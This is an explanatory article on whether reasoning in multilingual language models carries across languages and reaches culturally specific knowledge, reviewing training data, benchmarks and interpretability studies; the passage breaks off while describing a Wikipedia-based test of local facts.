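# Does reasoning transfer across languages in multilingual language models, and does it reach culturally specific knowledge?

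## What it means for reasoning to carry over between languages

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most current models are multilingual, so the same program answers questions in English, Korean, Swahili and dozens of other languages. However, their developers teach them to solve problems mainly with English material. Researchers who study cross-lingual reasoning ask how much of that ability is available to someone who writes in another language. They also ask whether the ability extends to problems that depend on local knowledge, such as the date of a national holiday or the traditional Korean way of counting age.

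### How developers make a multilingual model

Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjust the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective as standard. During pretraining, the model learns grammar and arithmetic from the text without being taught them separately, so the amount of text in each language matters.

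Most training text comes from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages, as a foundation for training most models, and reports that nearly half the pages in a typical month are in English. Swahili has over 100 million speakers, yet *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) gives its share of the archive as 0.01%, compared with 42.6% for English. The archive is also an imperfect sample of the web. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its collection had always leaned towards English, and asked speakers of other languages to submit the addresses of sites it had missed.

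Developers then filter and mix this material, and the result usually has a higher share of English than the web does. English made up 78% of the training text of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and Swahili 0.005%, according to *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). Many developers publish no such figures, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and measuring the proportion in each language. This method assumes that a model's unprompted output resembles its training text. The assumption held up fairly well for Llama 2, a Meta model whose language mix is public. The estimated and published language rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. By these estimates, all the widely used models they examined had a higher share of English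 than Common Crawl, including those that their makers present as multilingual.

Researchers call languages with plenty of training text high-resource and those with little low-resource. The shortage depends partly on how much text developers choose to include and partly on how much is available. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) drew French and Japanese samples about as large as its 100-billion-token English set. For Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, it used everything in its web collection and still had much less.

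After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The examples used for this are overwhelmingly in English. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that two of the most widely adopted open collections, OpenThoughts3 and the first release of Nvidia's Nemotron data, contain only English traces. For the second release, Nvidia translated the questions and answers into five languages but left the traces in English. General fine-tuning data can be more varied. In the mix for the open model *Apertus* (2025), multilingual examples make up 34% and regional material, such as questions drawn from Wikipedia and texts in Romansh, makes up another 23%.

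Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares its answer with the correct one, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. GRPO, a common algorithm, generates several attempts at each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. The method is easy to extend to other languages because a numerical answer is the same in all of them. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) spread mathematics problems over six languages and kept the answer key unchanged. But checking only the number leaves the model free to reason in any language, and in their experiment it went back to English.

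### Four things a model has to do

Suppose someone asks a model, in Korean: "Minji starts a 250-page book on 1 October and reads 20 pages every day. How many pages are left at the end of Hangeul Day?" Hangeul Day, the South Korean holiday that celebrates the Korean alphabet, falls on 9 October. Minji has read 180 pages in nine days, so 70 are left.

The model has to understand the question, recall the date, reason from the date to the number, and write the answer in Korean. Any one of these can go wrong while the other three go right:

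- **Understanding.** The model takes the question to be about pages already read. It has the correct date and multiplies correctly, and it answers 180.
- **Recall.** The model puts Hangeul Day on 3 October, which is a different Korean holiday. Its arithmetic is flawless and gives 190.
- **Reasoning.** The model has the right date but subtracts 1 from 9, counts eight days of reading and answers 90.
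- **Writing.** The trace arrives at 70, but the final sentence contains *ilgop* (seven) where it should have *ilheun* (seventy).

A model may answer a Korean question incorrectly because, for example, it misread the question or got a date wrong. Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish these errors, which need very different remedies. Better translation would help with the misreading but not with the wrong date.

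This four-part division combines two that researchers already use. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, split the work into understanding, reasoning and generating the answer. In one case of misunderstanding, Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was given a Swahili problem about oranges and generated a trace that described the text as confusing, then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. To measure how often each stage causes errors, they place a correct English translation at the start of the trace, which removes most misunderstanding, and read the answer from the trace instead of the final response, which removes errors in writing the final answer. They attribute the remaining shortfall to reasoning. The scheme has no separate stage for recall, which matters little in school mathematics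 but would mislead on the Hangeul Day problem, where a wrong date would count as bad reasoning.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, make a distinction that Kang and colleagues do not. They separate knowledge retrieval, in which the model recalls facts from its training, from knowledge-free reasoning, in which the question supplies every fact the model needs. They test knowledge-free reasoning with arithmetic, instructions for reordering words, and deductions about invented names. For example, if Alex is Aurora Vale and everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, then Alex is Omicron Delta. The Korean problem also becomes knowledge-free if the sentence "Hangeul Day is on 9 October" is added to it. If the model now answers correctly, it probably failed before because it did not recall the date.

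In practice the parts are not fully independent. When a model reasons in English about a Korean question, it often mistranslates the question, and *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that this happens especially in culture-specific contexts. If the model mistranslates the holiday's name, it will recall the wrong date, and a failure of understanding will look like a failure of recall.

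Writing is also more complicated for reasoning models because they write a trace and then an answer, and the two may be in different languages. Li and colleagues count a response as delivered only if the answer is correct, the visible reasoning is in the language the user asked for, and the text ends instead of looping. By that standard, a model can solve nearly every problem in Swedish and deliver none of them. When the reasoning is in another language, a user who wants only the answer loses nothing, but a student who wants to follow the steps loses most of the trace's value.

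### Two meanings of transfer

When people say that reasoning "transfers" between languages, they may mean that a model reasons equally well in both, solving as many problems in Korean as in English, or that training in one language improved its reasoning in the other. Strictly speaking, cross-lingual transfer is the second of these, and showing it requires comparing the model before and after training.

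Equal ability is the simpler of the two to measure. Kang and colleagues define the multilingual gap for a language as the model's accuracy in its best language minus its accuracy in that language on the same problems. A gap of zero means equal ability, but it doesn't show how the model acquired that ability. A developer with plenty of text and worked solutions in both French and Japanese could train a model to the same standard in each without either language contributing to the other.

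The reverse also happens. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1, an existing family of models made by fine-tuning the multilingual model Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 reasoning examples, all in English. On school mathematics in Telugu, a language of southern India, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 59.6%, compared with 50.8% for the original model. Training in English had evidently helped in Telugu, but the English score also rose, from 82.0% to 92.8%, so Telugu was at least as far behind as before.

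Some measures sit between the two meanings. Hu and colleagues fine-tune a model in one language and test it in another, and they report a cross-lingual transfer ratio. They take the questions that the model answers correctly in the training language, find the share that it also answers correctly in the other language, and correct for lucky guesses:

ratio = (share − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model gets 80 four-option questions right in English and 68 of those 80 right in Arabic. The share is 0.85 and chance is 0.25, so the ratio is (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the model can do in Arabic everything it can do in English. The ratio alone describes a similarity between languages after training. Hu and colleagues can read it as evidence of a gain because they also tested the models before fine-tuning, when the models did poorly.

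Researchers sometimes infer transfer only from how the trained model performs. PaLM solved more than a third of a set of school math problems in Swahili while also writing its reasoning steps in Swahili, and *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* concludes that some of this ability came from better-documented languages. That seems right, since it is hard to see how the Swahili text, 0.005% of the training data, could have taught multi-step arithmetic by itself. Still, the experiment did not compare PaLM with a version trained without the English text. Researchers who can train many models can measure the effect directly. *ATLAS* (2025) did this for pretraining, estimating how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others.

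### Translated and native benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Research across languages uses two main kinds. A translated benchmark is written in one language, usually English, and then translated into others. A native benchmark is written in the language it tests, often about local matters.

The best-known translated benchmark for reasoning is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), for which professional translators translated 250 English word problems into ten languages. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and the answer is a number written in the same numerals in every language. By early 2025 the leading models scored close to 90% on it, and *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) judged it too easy to distinguish between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built *PolyMath* (2025) as a harder successor. It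 has 500 problems in 18 languages, with 125 at each of four difficulty levels. The lowest level reuses problems from MGSM, and the highest consists of Olympiad problems and advanced mathematics.

Translating a benchmark has the great advantage of keeping the questions the same in every language. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts 11,829 questions on academic and professional subjects into 29 languages for this reason. If a model scores lower in Zulu than in French, the difference is not simply due to harder questions in Zulu.

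The questions may have been badly translated, however. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft translations of their harder problems and had language experts check them. At the second-highest difficulty level, the experts found content errors in 20% of the Swahili drafts, 16.8% of the Russian, 15.2% of the Japanese and 1.6% of the French, so the risk is not confined to low-resource languages. The experts corrected these errors, but a benchmark that kept them would make any model look weaker in Swahili than it is, because some questions would no longer match their answers.

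Translated benchmarks also keep the cultural focus of the original. Takase and Honda note that MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge, includes questions on US history and US law, which are still about the United States when translated into Japanese. A benchmark translated this way will not include questions about Hangeul Day. MGSM and PolyMath avoid this problem because their questions require almost no local knowledge. They are good tests of understanding and reasoning, but they barely measure whether a model can recall what a Korean schoolchild knows.

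Testing culturally specific knowledge requires native benchmarks, which are written in the language being tested rather than translated into it. KMMLU covers 45 subjects in Korean and TurkishMMLU covers nine in Turkish, while COPAL-ID tests reasoning about cause and effect in Indonesian situations that take some local knowledge to follow. Because each benchmark has different questions, their scores cannot be used to compare languages. If a model scores 70% on the Korean test and 60% on the Turkish one, it may be worse at Turkish, or the Turkish questions may be harder. Different models can be compared on the same native test, so these tests can show whether a model built for Korean does better on Korean matters than a general one.

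A model can also fail a native question at any of the four points, and a wrong answer alone does not show which. Asking the question again with something changed can locate the failure. If the model answers correctly once it is given the date, the failure was in recall. If it gives the date when asked in English but not in Korean, it has the fact but cannot retrieve it from Korean.

### Three views

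Hu and colleagues support the view that reasoning is a single skill that a model can apply in any language it knows well enough. The stages that Kang and colleagues describe rest on a second view, that a model translates the question into English, reasons in English and translates the answer back. Takase and Honda's work on Japanese supports a third view, that local knowledge stays tied to local text, so a model learns about Japan chiefly from what people have written in Japanese.

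## The view that reasoning is one skill shared by all languages

The argument that Hu and colleagues make for this view has three premises:

1. Reasoning is separable from recall. If the question supplies every necessary fact, what remains is reasoning alone.
2. A model does this remaining part with the same internal machinery in every language.
3. What a model learns about reasoning in one language is therefore available in every other language it knows well enough.

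Hu and colleagues therefore advise developers to gather text in many languages to improve a model's knowledge, but to focus more on the quality of the examples than on the number of languages when training it to reason.

"One skill" is a loose description. Anand and colleagues conclude from more than 300 papers that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviours, and that success at one kind of problem doesn't guarantee success at another. The view can still be true, since it only requires each behaviour to be shared across languages. But a result about arithmetic may not hold for other kinds of reasoning, such as legal argument.

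### Taking the facts out of the problem

To test the first premise, Hu and colleagues used two English question sets that come with the evidence needed to answer them. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The evidence for that question is that Caesar had three children, Genghis Khan had sixteen, and one man in 200 today has DNA traceable to Genghis Khan. QASC contains science questions, each with two facts as evidence. The researchers machine-translated both sets, fine-tuned models on the English versions and tested them in the other languages, with and without the evidence.

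Transfer was much better with the evidence, for all four models and in every language. With Llama 2 the researchers also varied the number of facts, and the transfer ratio fell as they left more out. The premise predicts this if recall is the part that transfers poorly. However, some of the improvement may come from easier reasoning, because the facts also show what is relevant. In the Genghis Khan question, for example, a model without the evidence has to realise that numbers of children matter.

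The evidence was also incomplete in places. For a question about whether you are likely to find a crucifix in Karachi, the supplied facts are that the crucifix is a Christian symbol and that most Pakistanis are Muslim. To use them, the model also needs the fact that Karachi is in Pakistan. Translation can introduce a gap that the original didn't have. An English arithmetic problem asks for the total number of tree frogs, poison frogs and wood frogs, whose names all contain the word "frog". The French version calls the tree frogs *rainettes*, so the model needs the additional fact that a *rainette* is a kind of *grenouille* (frog).

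To avoid such gaps, Hu and colleagues wrote new questions, the knowledge-free ones described earlier, with four options each. An arithmetic question gives two numbers, such as 11 and 645, and an operation, such as addition. GPT-4 drafted parallel templates in ten languages, people checked them, and a program filled in the numbers, words and invented names. The researchers fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, BLOOMZ, Mistral and Qwen 1.5) on 2,000 to 8,000 English questions of each type, then tested the models in German, French, Italian, Russian, Polish, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese.

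For seven of these nine languages, the transfer ratio was often above 0.9 and sometimes close to 1, which would be complete transfer. The exceptions were Arabic and Hebrew for Llama 2, and German and Hebrew for BLOOMZ. Hu and colleagues suspected that the models were weak in these languages, so they repeated the test with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained further on Arabic and Hebrew respectively. Transfer improved markedly in both languages, and the ratio for Hebrew passed 0.95. The choice of training language mattered much less, since Llama 2's ability carried over about as well when the researchers fine-tuned it on the Arabic or Hebrew questions instead as when they used German or Chinese.

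These figures are impressive, but they measure a narrow ability. The models had to output a single letter with no reasoning trace, so the experiment covers only problems that a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps. The template was also the same in every language. Some of what the models learned in English was probably the question format, since a model may well be able to add 11 and 645 without special training. Learning a question format in English and using it in Polish is transfer, but it is less than the transfer described in the third premise.

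### Similar activity inside the model

The second premise is about what happens inside the model, and high scores in two languages can't establish it. A model could use separate mechanisms for each language that work equally well.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers; the smallest Llama 2 has 32. For every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the next word. The layers contain many thousands of units, called neurons, which are more active for some inputs than for others.

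Hu and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same questions in ten languages and measured how closely its hidden states in different languages pointed in the same direction. They also divided the number of neurons active in every language by the average number active in a single language. Both measures were higher for the knowledge-free questions than for questions of pure recall, such as who sang a particular song. The difference was largest in layers 6 to 25. Fine-tuning on knowledge-free questions raised both measures further, while fine-tuning on recall questions did not. The researchers hypothesised from these results that models use similar neurons for reasoning in every language but store knowledge separately for each.

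This evidence is only correlational. A neuron can be active in ten languages without contributing to the answer in any of them, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify particular reasoning neurons. The comparison may also be confounded, because the knowledge-free questions all followed a fixed template and ended with the same sentence, "Which option should I choose?", in the relevant language, while the recall questions had no such template. The similarity of the knowledge-free questions might partly explain why their hidden states were more alike.

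### What happens when researchers change the internal states

To show that a part of a model matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, did this with 20 open models and six languages, including Thai and Swahili. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed how the model processed ordinary web text. They called the neurons that mattered in all six languages "shared" and the rest "exclusive". Each group made up roughly 0.3% of the model.

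They then switched off each group and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. In older models, such as the first Llama, the shared and exclusive neurons were about equally important. In newer ones, such as Qwen2.5, losing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage, in every language. So newer models depend on a small set of shared neurons. But the experiment measured how well the models predicted web text, and a neuron may be essential for producing any text at all without being involved in reasoning.

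A follow-up by the same researchers comes closer to testing reasoning. They trained only selected neurons on general documents in several languages, with no worked problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose shared neurons were already dominant, training the exclusive neurons raised scores on MGSM, the translated school mathematics test, by an average of 4.0 points. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the shared reasoning part was already good enough and the language-specific part was limiting the model. This fits the view, but training the exclusive neurons also gave the larger gain in a 1-billion-parameter model whose shared neurons were not dominant.

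Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used a more precise method called activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts, copied a hidden state from one run into the other, and recorded how the output changed. In one experiment, the first prompt asked Llama 2 to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the second asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time:

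- Up to layer 11, the copy had no effect, and the model produced "lemon" in Chinese.
- At layers 12 to 16, the model produced "lemon" in Italian.
- At later layers, it produced "book" in Italian.

In the middle case, the language had changed but the concept had not, so the two were at least partly separate. The layer numbers need careful interpretation, however. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes of its own patching experiments that changing one token's state shows what information is available there, but not necessarily where the model computed it.

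The model might still have had a separate concept of a book for each language, and a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts in five input languages and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the concepts were separate, averaging them should have produced an incoherent mixture. Instead, the model became more likely to produce the right Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts in one language pair gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from combining languages. The result was the same in several other models.

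Anthropic's researchers went from single words to a simple operation on them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which appeared in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They described the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as size or the French language. They then made three changes:

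- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. In all three languages the model now gave a synonym of "small", in the right language.
- They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that track the language of the prompt. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

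This is good evidence for the second premise, because the same English-derived features controlled the operation in all three languages. It is less clear how much of the mechanism the languages share in normal use. The researchers had to set the features to about six times their natural strength to get a synonym. Of the 27 multilingual features they examined, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had an important influence on the answer in all three.

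They also compared features across translated paragraphs on many topics. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) later found that the overlap between English and French was usually higher in the last sentence of a paragraph than in the first. They suggest that the model's understanding becomes richer as it reads. If so, a long problem may depend more on shared features than a one-line prompt does.

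Work on grammar suggests that there are limits to what models share across languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found common mechanisms across 15 languages for three grammatical patterns, including subject-verb agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and found that the mechanisms were only partly shared, with more sharing between languages that mark agreement in similar ways. Reasoning could well be more fully shared than grammar, because a sum is the same in every language while verb agreement varies.

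### Reasoning in more than one step

Finding an opposite takes one step, but Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, studied questions that take two, such as "What is the capital of Rod Laver's country?" The model has to get from the tennis player to Australia, and then from Australia to Canberra. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept only questions whose two halves the model could answer separately in that language, so a wrong answer to the whole question meant the model had failed to connect two facts it could recall.

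Such failures were common even in English. Llama connected the facts in 35% of the English questions and 30% to 35% of those in the other languages. Qwen connected them in 41% of the English questions and 25% to 33% of the others. The comparison is rough because different questions passed the filter in each language, but it suggests that Llama was nearly as good at connecting facts in Korean as in English, and that Qwen was not.

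The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads move information from one part of the text to another, and each model has 5,120 of them. The researchers found a general group that mattered in all five languages (70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen) and a separate group for each language other than English. These groups hardly overlapped, but some had as few as eight heads, which leaves little room for overlap.

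To see what each group did, they took questions that the model normally got right and replaced the group's output with an average value. The table gives the typical probability of the correct answer to a Korean question, converted from their results.

| Heads disabled | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 39% |
| General group | 6% | 12% |
| Korean group | 43% | 20% |

Disabling random heads barely changed these probabilities. Llama therefore relies mostly on the general group, while Qwen also relies heavily on heads specific to Korean. Kim and colleagues conclude that the machinery is partly shared and partly language-specific, which also seems the fairest reading of the second premise. Both models need a shared core of heads in every language tested, but they also use other heads.

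Kim and colleagues also doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. Llama then answered 37% to 52% of these questions correctly, depending on the language, and Qwen 12% to 35%. Strengthening random heads corrected only about 10% for Llama and 5% for Qwen. In many of these cases, the model had both the facts and the means to connect them, but did not use them effectively in the other language. These results support the third premise, that reasoning learned in one language is available in the others, but they also show that a model can fail to use an ability it has.

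### Removing the language

If reasoning and language are separate, removing information about the language should leave the reasoning intact, and might even improve it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, drew this idea from neuroscience, where studies have found that the brain's language areas are largely inactive while people reason. They calculated the average hidden state for each of 11 languages and found the directions in which these averages differed. While a model worked on a problem, they removed the part of its hidden state that lay in those directions in the middle layers, then restored it in the upper layers so that the model would still answer in the right language. All ten models they tested improved on MGSM, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points on average.

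Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cast doubt on what these gains mean. After completely removing the same kind of directions, they trained a simple classifier to identify the language from what was left. It was right more than 99.7% of the time, so most of the information about language must lie elsewhere too. They also tried 37 versions of the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B and checked whether each answer was both correct and in the language of the question. The most accurate version raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it gave many answers in another language, and the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The version that did best on this stricter measure raised that share by 1.6 points.

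Punglia and colleagues got similar gains in accuracy by giving the model worked examples in English or Chinese, without changing its internal states. Higher accuracy after such a change is therefore weak evidence that reasoning has been separated from language, because the model may simply have moved closer to English. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this in their own experiments, where the hidden states for other languages, even Chinese, shifted towards the English ones after the subtraction. Punglia and colleagues note that their procedure differed from the original, in which Qwen2.5-7B kept to the right language more often after the change, so they have not shown that the published gains were spurious.

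### Is the shared part neutral, or English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the best case that the middle layers lean towards English. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from partway through the model into a word as if it had come from the last layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four.

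The logit lens only reads a model's state, so Schut and colleagues added an intervention. They pushed the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a set of numbers to the hidden states, calculated from sentences about the topic in English or another language. Numbers from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in French or Dutch. They argue that the source language should make little difference in a neutral space.

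Anthropic's researchers reply to this work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they report genuinely multilingual features in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. The researchers take this to mean that the representation is multilingual and English is its default output. This could explain the logit lens results, since converting a middle layer directly into a word would tend to produce English even if the underlying concept were not specific to any language.

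The reply is less convincing against the intervention. Numbers calculated from English sentences may work better because models have seen more English and represent it more precisely, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole difference. The averaging experiment does not settle the question either. Dumas and colleagues used no English in the prompts they averaged, but if a model's concept of a book has an English slant in every language, the average has the same slant and would work just as well.

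The shared space probably favours English, to a degree that varies between models. This is only a limited problem for the view, because the space is still shared. It would be more serious for ideas that English has no word for. These experiments used words such as "book", "lemon" and "small", and Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test a concept like *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods. The findings also do not settle whether a model should write its reasoning trace in English, which is a question about its output.

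### What would count against the view

The clearest counterexample to this view would be a model that understands a language well, has every fact it needs, and still reasons much worse in it than in English. Hu and colleagues' results for Arabic and Hebrew looked like this until further training in those languages improved them. But if researchers attribute every failure to weak knowledge of the language, no result could count against the view. They need to measure comprehension separately, for example by checking whether the model can translate the question correctly.

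Evidence from inside the model could also count against this view. If disabling a group of heads removed a model's ability to reason in Korean but not in Spanish or English, that would be hard to reconcile with the second premise. Qwen's Korean heads provide part of this evidence, since disabling them roughly halved the probability of a correct Korean answer. The decisive comparison would be to disable the same heads and ask the same questions in the other languages. Training provides another test. It would contradict the third premise if a model learned a skill in English but could not use it in a language it knew well.

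If reasoning is one skill shared by all languages, a model should also be able to apply a culturally specific rule in any language it reads well, as long as the question includes the rule. In the traditional Korean system, for example, a child is one year old at birth and becomes a year older every New Year's Day. A model may not know this rule, or may recall it only when someone asks in Korean. But if the question includes it, applying it should be no harder than applying an invented rule of the same complexity.

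## The view that local knowledge stays with the language it was learned in

On this view, skills such as arithmetic transfer between languages, but a model learns facts about a place mainly from text in the local language and has trouble recalling them in any other. For example, a model can learn multiplication from English text and then multiply in Japanese, but it can't learn from English text who founded a small museum in rural Japan if nobody has written about the museum in English. This view is compatible with shared reasoning, and Hu and colleagues, who argue that reasoning is shared, also suggested that models store knowledge separately for each language.

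The view combines a claim about learning with a claim about recall, and either could be true without the other. A model might need Japanese text to learn who founded a museum in Japan, but then be able to name the founder in any language. Or it might learn the name from English text and still fail to produce it when asked in Japanese. Developers need more Japanese text if the problem is learning, but if the problem is recall, they need to improve the model's retrieval of facts it has already learned.

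### Which abilities follow Japanese text

Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, compared 35 models on 19 benchmarks, ten in Japanese and nine in English. Eleven of the models were mainly English, four were multilingual, five were trained largely on Japanese from the start, and fifteen were existing models trained further on Japanese text.

The researchers first checked whether models that did well on one benchmark also did well on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of scores rose exactly in step, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation between the English and Japanese versions of the same test was 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for school mathematics and 0.98 for programming. But scores on NIILC, a set of encyclopaedia questions that covers Japanese history, geography and notable people, correlated negatively with scores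 on most of the English tests, so models that were better in English tended, if anything, to know less about Japan.

To look for broader patterns, Saito and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises many scores with a few. It finds the weighted combination of the 19 scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Then it finds a second combination, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining difference, and so on. Three components were easy to interpret:

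- The first accounted for 65.2% of the variation. Nearly every test in both languages contributed to it, so it looks like general ability.
- The second accounted for 15.4%. It depended mostly on two sets of questions about Japan and on translation from English into Japanese.
- The third accounted for 7.0% and mainly reflected arithmetic and programming, again in both languages.

Japanese reading comprehension correlated with general ability and had little relation to the second component. Poor reading of Japanese is therefore unlikely to be the main reason some models did badly on questions about Japan.

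Finally, the researchers compared these abilities with the computation used to train each model in each language, which they roughly estimated by multiplying the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens it had seen in that language. General ability had a correlation of 0.916 with English computation. The Japanese component had a correlation of 0.779 with Japanese computation but only 0.164 with English computation, so additional English text apparently did little for knowledge of Japan. Accuracy on NIILC differed by about 40 percentage points between the models with the lowest and highest values on the Japanese component.

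This is good evidence that Japanese text matters for Japanese facts, but weaker evidence that English text taught the models their Japanese arithmetic. General ability correlated slightly more strongly with total computation (0.938) than with English computation, and developers who spend more on training probably also have better data and methods. Saito and colleagues trained no models, so they could not vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed. They also had to estimate many of the token counts, for example by assuming that half the text was Japanese when developers of Japanese models gave no figures.

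Many of the models were also closely related, since fifteen were made by further training other models. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 20 models trained from scratch and found similar components. However, they also reviewed earlier experiments on other local models, and eight of the nine studies that measured commonsense reasoning reported a gain from text in the local language. Local text may therefore improve some skills as well as knowledge.

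The study also doesn't separate the two claims, because its questions about Japan were only in Japanese. A wrong answer could mean that a model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact from English and could not recall it in Japanese.

### Controlling what a model reads

The direct way to separate learning from recall is to control which facts appear in each language's training data. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small English model and trained it further on Persian text. They prepared 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, including 114 about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of these facts. If the model could still correctly complete a Persian sentence about where Einstein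 died, it had most likely carried the fact over from English.

The model chose between five possible endings, and the wrong ones were plausible. For an Iranian's birthplace, they were other major Iranian cities, so the model could not succeed just by recognising an Iranian name. In this test, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts about the Persian-speaking world carried over at close to the rate expected from guessing.

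Both claims receive some support here. English text mentions Persian subjects orders of magnitude less often, so it gives a model little chance to learn about them. Knowledge of Persian subjects that appear often in English did carry over moderately well. But frequent mention was not enough, since the model had learned many facts in English that it could not retrieve in Persian. The main reservation is that the model has only 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

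Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, gained even closer control by inventing facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added documents stating 2,048 such facts to the training text of two-language models and varied how often each fact appeared in each language, from zero to 1,000 times. This let them work out how much a mention in one language helps a model answer a question in the other, compared with a mention in the question's own language.

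In a small English–Arabic model, a mention in the other language counted 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. If the last figure holds across the range, a thousand mentions in one language help with a question in the other as much as 59 mentions in that second language would. That could explain why famous facts seem to cross between languages and obscure ones do not, since thousands of English mentions can be enough to make a fact available in Arabic even at this reduced rate.

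English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary and script. To remove these differences, Gaber and colleagues then trained models on two copies of English that had the same words and grammar but separate sets of tokens, as if every word had two unrelated code numbers. Learning a fact in one copy gave the models no measurable help with questions in the other.

A model represents each token by a list of numbers. Forcing matching tokens in the two copies to share a fifth of their numbers raised the value of a mention in the other copy to only 8.6%, but sharing half raised it to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep facts apart, even without any difference in culture or grammar. This helps to explain why script might matter. Spanish and Indonesian are unrelated but use the same alphabet, so they share many tokens, especially in names, while English and Arabic share hardly any.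 Tokens may not be the whole explanation for real languages, though. Using a dictionary to convert Arabic words into English tokens raised the figure from 0.9% to 12.6%, which is still far from full sharing.

### Two tests of local facts

Researchers usually cannot control what a large commercial model is trained on, so they look for facts that probably appeared in only one language in its training data. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) took such facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, wrote a question from each article and translated it into the other 11. For example, the German edition has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. A model that has learned this from German text should be able to name him when asked in Korean.

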